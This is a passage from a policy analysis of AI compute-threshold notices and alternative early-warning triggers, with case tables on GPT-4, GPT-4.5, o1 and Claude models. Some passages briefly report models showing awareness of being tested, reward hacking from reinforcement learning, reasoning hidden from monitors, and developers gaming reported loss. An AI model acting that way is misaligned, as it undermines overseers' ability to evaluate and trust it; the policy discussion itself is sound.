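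OpenAI's later requests also suggest that compute was not the main obstacle. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. The company also wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. These changes would broaden the definition of an incident and apply the law earlier, but they would not help if the models were too small to count as frontier models.

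California published its review on November 18. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not say which provision kept the incident out. The recommendations it lists go well beyond the compute threshold. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also expand incident reporting, require companies to have verified ways to shut their models down, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

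The announcement does not include a new compute figure. The Department of Technology is to consider any change to the figure in its yearly review, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes SB 53 as the narrower successor to the vetoed SB 1047. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53's sponsors also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 while the bill was before the legislature. The new recommendations would bring independent oversight back. The incident offers only a limited lesson about compute notices. California might have learned from a notice that OpenAI was training a large model, but the state did not require the company to report what happened when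 it tested the model.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-known large run with a modest result. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but it can be roughly estimated. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stood for about a 100-fold increase in compute, so half a step would be about tenfold. Epoch AI's usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 near 2 × 10^26.

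The other estimate starts from the cost of GPT-4.5's pre-training, which Epoch AI puts at around $200 million in an article on why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. At the price Heim and Koessler calculated, about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, this would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Both estimates put the model above the American threshold, though a threefold overestimate would be enough to mean it was actually below.

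OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service less than five months after release, although an official notified of that run would have expected something remarkable. A comparison in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, helps to explain the withdrawal. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures. The losses come from OpenAI, and the scores come from Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index.

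| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 improved as scaling laws predict. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, more than a year's improvement at OpenAI's earlier pace, which Cotra and Denain (2026) put at 0.022 a year in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. GPT-4.5 also scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. But o1, fully released two months earlier, had scored higher still with no improvement in loss.

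Without reasoning models, GPT-4.5 might have looked like a jump. Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models gained only about 6 points a year on its index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130. At that rate, a successor eight months later would have scored about 134. GPT-4.5 scored 137, about half a year ahead of the trend. The official would therefore have been right to expect a gain from the large run but wrong about where it would stand relative to the frontier, because reasoning models had advanced the frontier in the meantime and a count of GPT-4.5's operations could not have shown that.

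GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was better than GPT-4.5 and, on Epoch AI's estimate, used less training compute. Epoch AI's explanation is that from about September 2024, tripling the compute for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pre-training, at a much lower cost. For a model like GPT-4.5, with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, while tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training techniques could match GPT-4.5's overall performance with about $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 and probably needed more compute than this, but Epoch AI gives no reliable total for it.

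GPT-5 was not a jump either. On the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, it scored 1.05 points above GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. Their trend of 0.55 points a year would have given a gain of 1.3 points. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show that a developer's smaller run can produce its better model when the method changes between runs. This may be temporary, since Epoch AI argued that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

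Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is a less dramatic but better documented example. When it appeared in July 2024, it was among the best models anyone could download and roughly level with the leading closed models. A notice about its training run would have preceded a capable model, but not a jump at the frontier.

### Jumps that did follow larger runs

GPT-4 is the clearest example of a jump in capability following a large increase in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 65 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. OpenAI has never confirmed the estimate, which depends partly on leaked details. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the first ChatGPT had scored in around the bottom tenth. Other researchers later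 argued that this ranking was too generous, but GPT-4 also improved on many other exams.

A notice would also have come well before GPT-4's release. OpenAI said the model finished training in August 2022, seven months earlier. GPT-4 used about twice the compute needed to trigger a notice at a threshold of 10^25 operations, but too little to trigger one at the 10^26 threshold that President Biden chose seven months after its release.

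The next large rise came with o1, which did not need a new run of that kind. Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training. The equal losses in the table above support the assumption that GPT-4o was the base. On Epoch AI's index, the top score rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 to o1's 142.5 in six months, a gain that would have taken two years at the pace of the older models. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on its index rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models.

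At a threshold of 10^25, officials would have received a notice for GPT-4o, which came out four months before the preview of o1. They could count that notice as an early warning of o1 only if it also covered later versions of GPT-4o. At a threshold of 10^26, they would have received no notice.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent candidate for a jump from a larger run, and the jump itself is well documented. Besides the seven-month lead in cybersecurity that Epoch AI measured, it scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend on Anthropic's general index, putting it five months ahead. It also discovered previously unknown flaws, including one that the California State Assembly says had been in OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, for 27 years.

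The size of the run is not documented. Commentators point to the model's price, about five times that of Anthropic's previous best, as a sign of a much larger network. In the discussion on backslashN's page, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, notes that McCandlish's statement is consistent with a total above 10^26 for Mythos and the related public Fable models. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 as a working assumption for Fable 5. Neither the price nor the assumption is a measurement, and companies also set prices by demand and by how many chips they have free.

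Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon after announcing Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend. If a new method had produced the Mythos jump, one might have expected Opus 4.7 to benefit too. This is further indirect evidence that a larger run produced the jump, although Anthropic may have reserved a new method for its largest model.

OpenAI's latest models may belong here too. Pachocki (2026) published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain find that since February 2026 the loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times the earlier pace. Larger runs, better data or better methods could explain such a sudden change. OpenAI has not released the training compute figures that would distinguish these explanations, so the case can't count for either side yet.

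### Hits, misses and false alarms in the record

The table sorts these cases as if each threshold had required a notice at the time. "Neither" means the model would not have required a notice and was not a jump in capability. AlphaFold 2 counts as a jump within its own field.

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Jump? | At 10^25 | At 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Below 7.5 × 10^21 | Calculated from DeepMind's hardware | Yes, in biology | Miss | Miss |
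| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate | Yes | Hit | Miss |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Calculated from Meta's figures | No | False alarm | Neither |
| o1 (2024) | About 4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's speculative guess | Yes | Hit, if GPT-4o's notice counts | Miss |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 4 × 10^24 | Epoch AI's estimate, close to DeepSeek's figures | Only among downloadable models | Neither | Neither |
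| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 2–3 × 10^26 | Two rough calculations | No | False alarm | False alarm |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's estimate | No | Probably a false alarm | Unclear |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Unpublished | Outsiders' guesses | Yes | Probable hit | Probable hit |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement | Unknown | Unclear | Misses, if any were jumps |

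Without its last row, the table has four jumps and four other releases. If the probable entries are right, a threshold of 10^25 would have brought notices before three of the jumps and three of the other releases. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a notice would not have helped predict a jump. A threshold of 10^26 would have brought notices before one jump and one other release, which is again a ratio of 1. If GPT-5 also passed that threshold, the count of other releases rises to two and the ratio falls to 0.5.

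Those ratios mostly reflect how the cases were chosen. People remember GPT-4.5 because it disappointed them and DeepSeek-R1 because it surprised them, while hundreds of small models that nobody expected to break new ground are missing. If we added 96 such models, none with a notice or a jump, the 10^25 threshold would have 3 false alarms among 100 ordinary releases, and its ratio would rise from 1 to 25. Both ratios would be correct, but the higher one mainly shows that the threshold filters out small models, while the lower one shows how well it warns of jumps.

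Reclassifying a single case also changes the result. If officials had counted R1 as a jump because anyone could download it, the 10^25 threshold would have had hits for three of five jumps and false alarms for all three cases that weren't jumps, lowering the ratio from 1 to 0.6. If they had instead not counted GPT-4o's notice as a warning of o1, the ratio would have fallen to 0.67.

DeepSeek, Meta and DeepMind published enough to place their models above or below each threshold with some confidence, and all three are well below 10^26. The compute figures for models that might have exceeded 10^26 matter most, but they are the least certain because the table depends on guesses. Nesov had put the original training of one generation of Claude Opus at 3 × 10^26 operations. After McCandlish's disclosure, Nesov worked through what would have to change if the real figure were a quarter of that, which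 would be below the American threshold. An overestimate of that size for GPT-4.5 would remove the only clear false alarm at 10^26, and a similar one for Mythos Preview would remove the only hit.

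## Other triggers and fuller notices

A government can try to improve compute notices by changing what triggers them or what they contain. The trigger determines which models officials hear about, so changing it mainly leads to fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse. Fuller notices can help officials tell an unusual run from a routine one. They don't reduce lead time if the developer can supply the added information before training, but the most reliable evidence, a test of the finished model, is available only after training.

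### A lower threshold for large developers

Anthropic wants a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, mainly to reduce misses. Jared Kaplan's December essay suggests that a threshold of 10^26 could miss more models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run, even without limiting the pace of its research. Officials would then get no notice of any of its models.

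David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes an October post in which Sacks attacks a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He says some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on November 30 he also argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, and that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

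The figure of 10^27 doesn't fit what Anthropic has since disclosed. Most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26, so they exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. Other companies' best models may be near 10^27, but those companies have not published their totals.

Sacks has a better case on cost. Renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, which many startups could raise. Whether a law would cover those startups depends on how it defines a large developer, and their burden depends on what it requires. A notice would add little cost because the company has already calculated the number it reports, while outside evaluations and audits cost far more. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a duty to have outside evaluators assess models and company practices, but no duty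 to report a training run. A government could address much of the objection by requiring notices at 10^25 FLOP and imposing the expensive duties only for models it selects.

The lower threshold would have caught GPT-4 and probably o1, but it would also have raised a false alarm for Llama 3.1 405B. Its benefit would fade as capabilities came to need less compute. If that compute keeps halving every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 will take 10^25 by early 2029, and the lower threshold will miss the kinds of jumps that the higher one misses now. Officials would also have more computing clusters to check. backslashN points out that one plan for an international agreement would let companies publish their algorithms because inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them, and that watching them all becomes harder as the necessary clusters shrink.

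### A definition that moves with the frontier

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, focuses more on false alarms. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and forecasters expect hundreds to follow. The article recommends that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

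EU law already contains a version of this idea. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can avoid the classification by showing that its model is weaker than those. This spares the provider some duties but does little for early warning, because the provider can prove this only after training the model, when the notice has already served as a warning.

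A definition relative to the frontier also requires officials to know where the frontier is. Suppose a law covers every model within five points of the best one on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. On the scores that 机器之心 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 176.4 points and Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, has 179.4, so the law would cover Astra. But Anthropic also has an unreleased model with 186.3 points. Measured against that one, Astra is almost ten points behind and falls outside the law. (The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as the public can use them.)

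If the law counts only released models, an official can apply it using public information, but its measure of the frontier will be out of date. If it also counts unreleased models, a company can't tell whether it is covered without knowing its rivals' confidential scores. The authority would then have to collect the scores and tell each company whether the law applies to it.

### Duties that follow the developer

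A law can instead base a company's duties on its revenue or spending, regardless of the size of its next training run. This would reduce misses when a large developer builds a better model below the compute threshold or improves an old one with a little reinforcement learning. Most existing laws, including California's, use company size only as an additional test alongside a compute threshold.

New York considered a broader rule. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the RAISE Act at first covered models distilled from frontier models and set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. The state would have learned more about how abilities spread to small models if the act still covered distilled models, though a distilled model is rarely the first to have an ability.

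*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make as it puts SB 53 into practice. A revenue test is weak for early warning because revenue usually comes after the capability. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it had released ChatGPT, and would almost certainly have fallen below California's $500 million revenue threshold. The state would then have had no notice of one of the clearest jumps on record. A spending test would work better, since a company has to pay for chips and researchers before it has anything to sell.

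Size also determines only who must report, so the law still needs an event or a date that makes a report due. A covered company could report every three months, but that is slow compared with the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September, so one quarterly report might have covered two of these models after their release. If the company instead had to report every new training run and every round of post-training, officials would miss little but would receive many notices, most of them routine.

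### Triggers based on tested capability

According to Transformer, Governor Gavin Newsom questioned in 2024 whether regulation should depend on the number of computations rather than on an evaluation of a system's actual risks. A trigger based on testing could miss fewer dangerous models that took little compute to train, and raise fewer false alarms about harmless models that took a lot.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) want the government to measure frontier models itself, using a combined score such as Epoch AI's index. They suggest including some private benchmarks, so that companies can't prepare for them, and giving outside testers access to unreleased models. They aim to control the pace of AI development, but officials could use the same scores as a trigger.

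Anthropic's figures show how much officials would learn by testing unreleased models. The company's internal models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, a rise of 10.5 points in three months that would have taken about nine months at its earlier pace. Someone watching only the released models would have seen Fable 5.2 at 179.4 but not the later progress.

But the developer's staff can start using a model as soon as training ends, so a notice based on a test of the finished model gives almost no lead time. One remedy is to delay that use. 机器之心 describes a proposal by Dario Amodei that companies wait some days before using a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, which would give testers time to examine it. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer delay, perhaps nine months from the end of training. Either delay would slow the company's research,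 and a nine-month one could keep it from using its best model for research until a rival had a better one.

The trigger also depends on the quality of the testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators much the same access as their own staff. But Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently. In Anthropic's own audits, Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested of the four recent models the company compared.

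### Plans and predictions before training

A government can keep the compute trigger and ask for more information when it is met. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, examines what that could include. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, and to share details with trusted governments where they could not publish them. Belfield works out what they could share before a run begins:

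- the expected start and end dates and the expected compute
- a description of the training data, including how much biological sequence data it contains
- the expected capability of the model, and whether it may approach one of the company's own risk thresholds
- the plan for watching the model's abilities and risks during training
- the location, owner, power source and capacity of the computing cluster, and how the company protects it
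- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Some of these items are useful even if nobody can predict what the model will do. Testers who know the end date can have staff ready when training finishes, and a cyber agency that knows the location can help protect the cluster from spies.

Officials can also check the items in a notice against one another. Belfield notes that training time, compute, data and expected capability should be in proportion if scaling laws hold, so a figure that is out of line gives officials a reason to ask questions. This makes a false compute figure harder to hide, but it is a weaker check on the capability forecast, because two companies with the same compute and amount of data can get very different results.

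A forecast mainly helps with false alarms. If a company reports a large run and predicts an ordinary model, officials can save their effort for runs with more worrying forecasts. But the company has a reason to predict ordinary results, since a worrying forecast invites scrutiny. Officials can compare each forecast with the finished model and learn whose forecasts to trust, though they may see only one or two large runs a year from each company.

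Belfield expects the paperwork to be a small part of the cost of a frontier run, because companies already have almost all of this information. Losing secrecy is the larger drawback. Rivals could use the dates to time their own releases and the compute figure to estimate costs. Publishing a cluster's location might help attackers, although Belfield observes that outsiders can often identify the biggest sites from satellite pictures of their power supply. Belfield recommends disclosing the most sensitive items only to the government.

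Belfield concedes that surprises happen during training even when everyone forecasts as well as they can. A notice can allow for this if the developer must update it with test results from partly trained versions of the model. These updates would give less warning than a forecast but would rest on much better evidence. Anthropic held its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use because of signs like these, and an agency that received the same signs could have begun its own preparations while training continued.

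### Effective compute

A developer could also report the effective compute of a run, which accounts for improvements in methods that a FLOP total leaves out. A threshold defined in effective compute would miss fewer runs because of better algorithms, without a legislature having to lower it every few years. But the developer would have to calculate how much more efficient its new methods are, and the result depends on the size of the models it compares.

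*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" model, which uses only part of its network for each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report 5.5 × 10^25 if it relied on small experiments, or 2 × 10^26 if it relied on large ones. Only the second figure exceeds the American threshold.

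Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, against recent methods at roughly the scale they use. If so, each company's own series of figures would be fairly reliable. Companies would still be hard to compare with each other, because they start from different baselines. To check the multiplier, an auditor would also have to repeat large and expensive training runs.

Efficiency is also among a developer's most valuable secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A government could receive efficiency figures in confidence, but its files would then be an attractive target for spies.

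### A breakdown of all compute

A notice about a single training run leaves out the experiments before it and the model's use afterwards. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies account for all the compute they use, with a new disclosure perhaps every two weeks. A company would log each job's owner, chip type, time and other details, and convert the total compute into hours on a standard chip. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by purpose, and an outside auditor would verify the result.

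In the example, the company uses 64% of its compute for research that improves AI capabilities, which includes training new models, running experiments, producing training data, and using its own models for this work. Serving customers takes 19%, and another 2% goes to customer requests whose results feed back into training. Classifiers that detect misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

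Disclosing how a company divides its compute would show officials activity that a training-run notice misses. If a company moved a fifth of its chips from serving customers to capabilities research, officials would see the change of strategy long before the company had a model to report. The disclosure would also cover the compute that developers use for reinforcement learning and for the internal agents that now do much of the research. But officials would learn much less about what the company is building than they would from a training-run notice, since a rising research share could mean a better model, a failed experiment or slow sales.

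Short projects would be hard to detect. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, so a report every two weeks could easily have come after they had finished. A company with a million chips, each sustaining 2 × 10^14 operations per second, would perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in two weeks. Even the higher of the earlier estimates for the Navier–Stokes work, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would be only 1.2% of that total.

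Dean and Larsen designed the breakdown to verify a slowdown, in which the share for capabilities research might fall to 20%. It suits that purpose better than predicting jumps. The company has to keep extensive logs and give auditors deep access, and Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research crisply. In each disclosure, they would have the company estimate the error rate and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities research. Companies could start by including the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, but Dean and Larsen want the figures moved quickly to financial reports or another channel where misreporting brings legal liability.

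Anthropic has proposed publishing similar figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Together, these measurements come closer to an early warning than compute shares alone. If AI does more of the research while people oversee less of it, officials have reason to expect faster progress, though they still can't tell which model will bring it.

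### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity, the exponential of a model's loss, measures the model's uncertainty. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that the ability to predict text, or equivalently to compress it, is the source of the general intelligence that developers later direct towards particular tasks, so he wants companies to use perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

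A measure of this kind is useful because it reduces a broad range of abilities to one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks. It may also signal new abilities before anyone has thought of a test for them, and the developer can apply it before reinforcement learning begins.

Pachocki also suggests using it to limit development. Companies would agree on a value that none may pass until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior, and would then agree on the next one. Pachocki's example of the progress needed is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea and argued that common limits would help ensure safety and control, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

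Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, it will reach 0.70 in early February 2027 and 0.68 about seven weeks later. At the older pace of 0.022 a year, it would not reach 0.70 until 2028.

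This warning is more specific than any FLOP total, but it gives a date without identifying what to prepare for. Pachocki writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Mowshowitz quotes a similar objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Kaplan's figures and objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 with the losses of Anthropic's models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The figures below, reported by 机器之心, compare each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index.

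| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

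Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. Kaplan concludes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Even among the newest models, the same fall in loss can come with different gains in capability score. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell three times as much, but the score rose by only 2.0 points. Rounding may explain some of this, since a fall of 0.002 could really be nearly 0.003. Loss and capability are also loosely related in OpenAI's models, whose capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much as their loss since early 2026, according to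 a METR analysis that 机器之心 describes.

The November model better supports using loss as a warning. Its loss was 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's, nearly as large a drop as Anthropic's models had made in the year from mid-2024, and the model scored 6.9 points higher. An official who knew its loss right after pre-training would have had good reason to expect an unusual model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the number. A company facing a limit could make its model look worse at predicting text by changing the last stage of pre-training, by giving the model an additional training objective, or by testing it on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not weaken the final product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look worse on ordinary capability tests is harder, because the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results.

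The third is that a limit on pre-training would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with a lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan acknowledges that problem but thinks better pre-training also improves the monitors.

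### Would predicted perplexity improve a notice?

The worry that developers will turn to heavier reinforcement learning applies to limits but hardly to notices, because a developer that only has to report its expected loss has no reason to choose a smaller model. Developers also have less incentive to manipulate the reported loss, unless it determines which duties follow. But loss still doesn't capture capability gains from reinforcement learning, which is a serious problem for notices too. An alarm based on falling loss would have gone off for GPT-4.5 but not for o1, and both results would have been wrong.

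Expected loss would still be a useful addition to a FLOP total because it reflects better methods and data as well as more compute, and a developer can estimate it from small models before the main run. An official could then see that a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP was likely to produce a much better base model than the last run of the same size. Officials would miss fewer jumps caused by progress in pre-training, with no loss of lead time.

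The official would have to compare each model with the same company's earlier ones. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove that difference, but the companies also use different test texts. OpenAI, for instance, measures loss on its own code.

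Even one company's series may contain errors. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the company's figures may not account for this. Mowshowitz also notes that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, as the company acknowledges. A regulator could keep a larger, secret collection of text and have every company test its models on it. The regulator would have to replace the collection regularly, because a model predicts text it has trained on unusually well.

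### One training run, two notices

A hypothetical training run shows how the additions help. On February 1, a developer notifies an agency that it will train a model with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The agency knows that the developer's last major model used 10^26 FLOP.

If the notice gives only total compute, an official can infer that the run exceeds the American threshold and that renting the chips would cost about $100 million at 2024 prices. Compute has grown by 40%, which corresponded to about five weeks of frontier progress on Epoch AI's scale. Because efficiency usually varies between models, the new model has only about a 57% chance of being better than a typical model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the official would file the notice as routine.

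The fuller notice for the same run gives the official more to work with.

| Item | Developer's answer | What the official can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by stage | 1.2 × 10^26 for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning | One seventh of the compute comes after pre-training |
| Model and data | 1 trillion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | The usual formula gives 1.2 × 10^26, so the pre-training figure is plausible |
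| Cluster and dates | 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, from March 1 to May 9 | The chips can also perform about 1.2 × 10^26 in that time |
| Efficiency | Pre-training methods 4 times as efficient as last time | Effective pre-training compute is 4.8 × 10^26 relative to the last model |
| Expected loss | 0.015 lower than the last model, which improved by 0.014 | The base model should be an ordinary step forward |
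| Expected score | 190–196 on July 1; the last model had 180 on January 1 | At 14 points a year, the trend would give 187, so the forecast is 3–9 points above it |
| Focus of reinforcement learning | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Testers should start with hacking |
| Compute breakdown | Capabilities research has risen from 50% to 65% of all compute in three months | The company is putting more effort into new models, though not necessarily this one |

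If the developer had reserved the cluster until June 29 for pre-training alone, the chips could have performed 2.1 × 10^26 operations, and the official would have asked what the rest was for. Here the figures agree. The 4.8-fold increase in effective compute equals about six months of frontier progress, as expected six months after the last model. The expected loss also suggests an ordinary improvement. But the developer predicts a score well above the trend, so the extra gain probably comes from reinforcement learning, and most of that training concerns hacking. The official now has a specific question for the developer and a reason to call in cybersecurity testers.

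The forecast may still be wrong. Suppose the developer must also send the agency test results during training. The results on April 5, halfway through pre-training, are unremarkable. On June 1, after three weeks of reinforcement learning, the model completes 40% of the tasks on a difficult hacking test, up from 12% for its predecessor. Staff begin using it on June 10, 129 days after the agency received the forecast but only nine days after a test showed the jump.

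The agency can judge the additions by how well they separate jumps from routine releases. In the earlier invented example, four of 20 notices preceded jumps, so a bare notice meant a 20% chance of a jump. Suppose developers predict results well above the trend in three of those four cases and in three of the other 16. Half of the six high forecasts would then precede a jump, which might justify alerting hospitals and power companies. The fourth jump would follow one of the 14 routine forecasts. If developers learned to predict an ordinary result every time, a notice would again mean a 20% chance of a jump, and the agency would discover this only after comparing several years of forecasts with the finished models.
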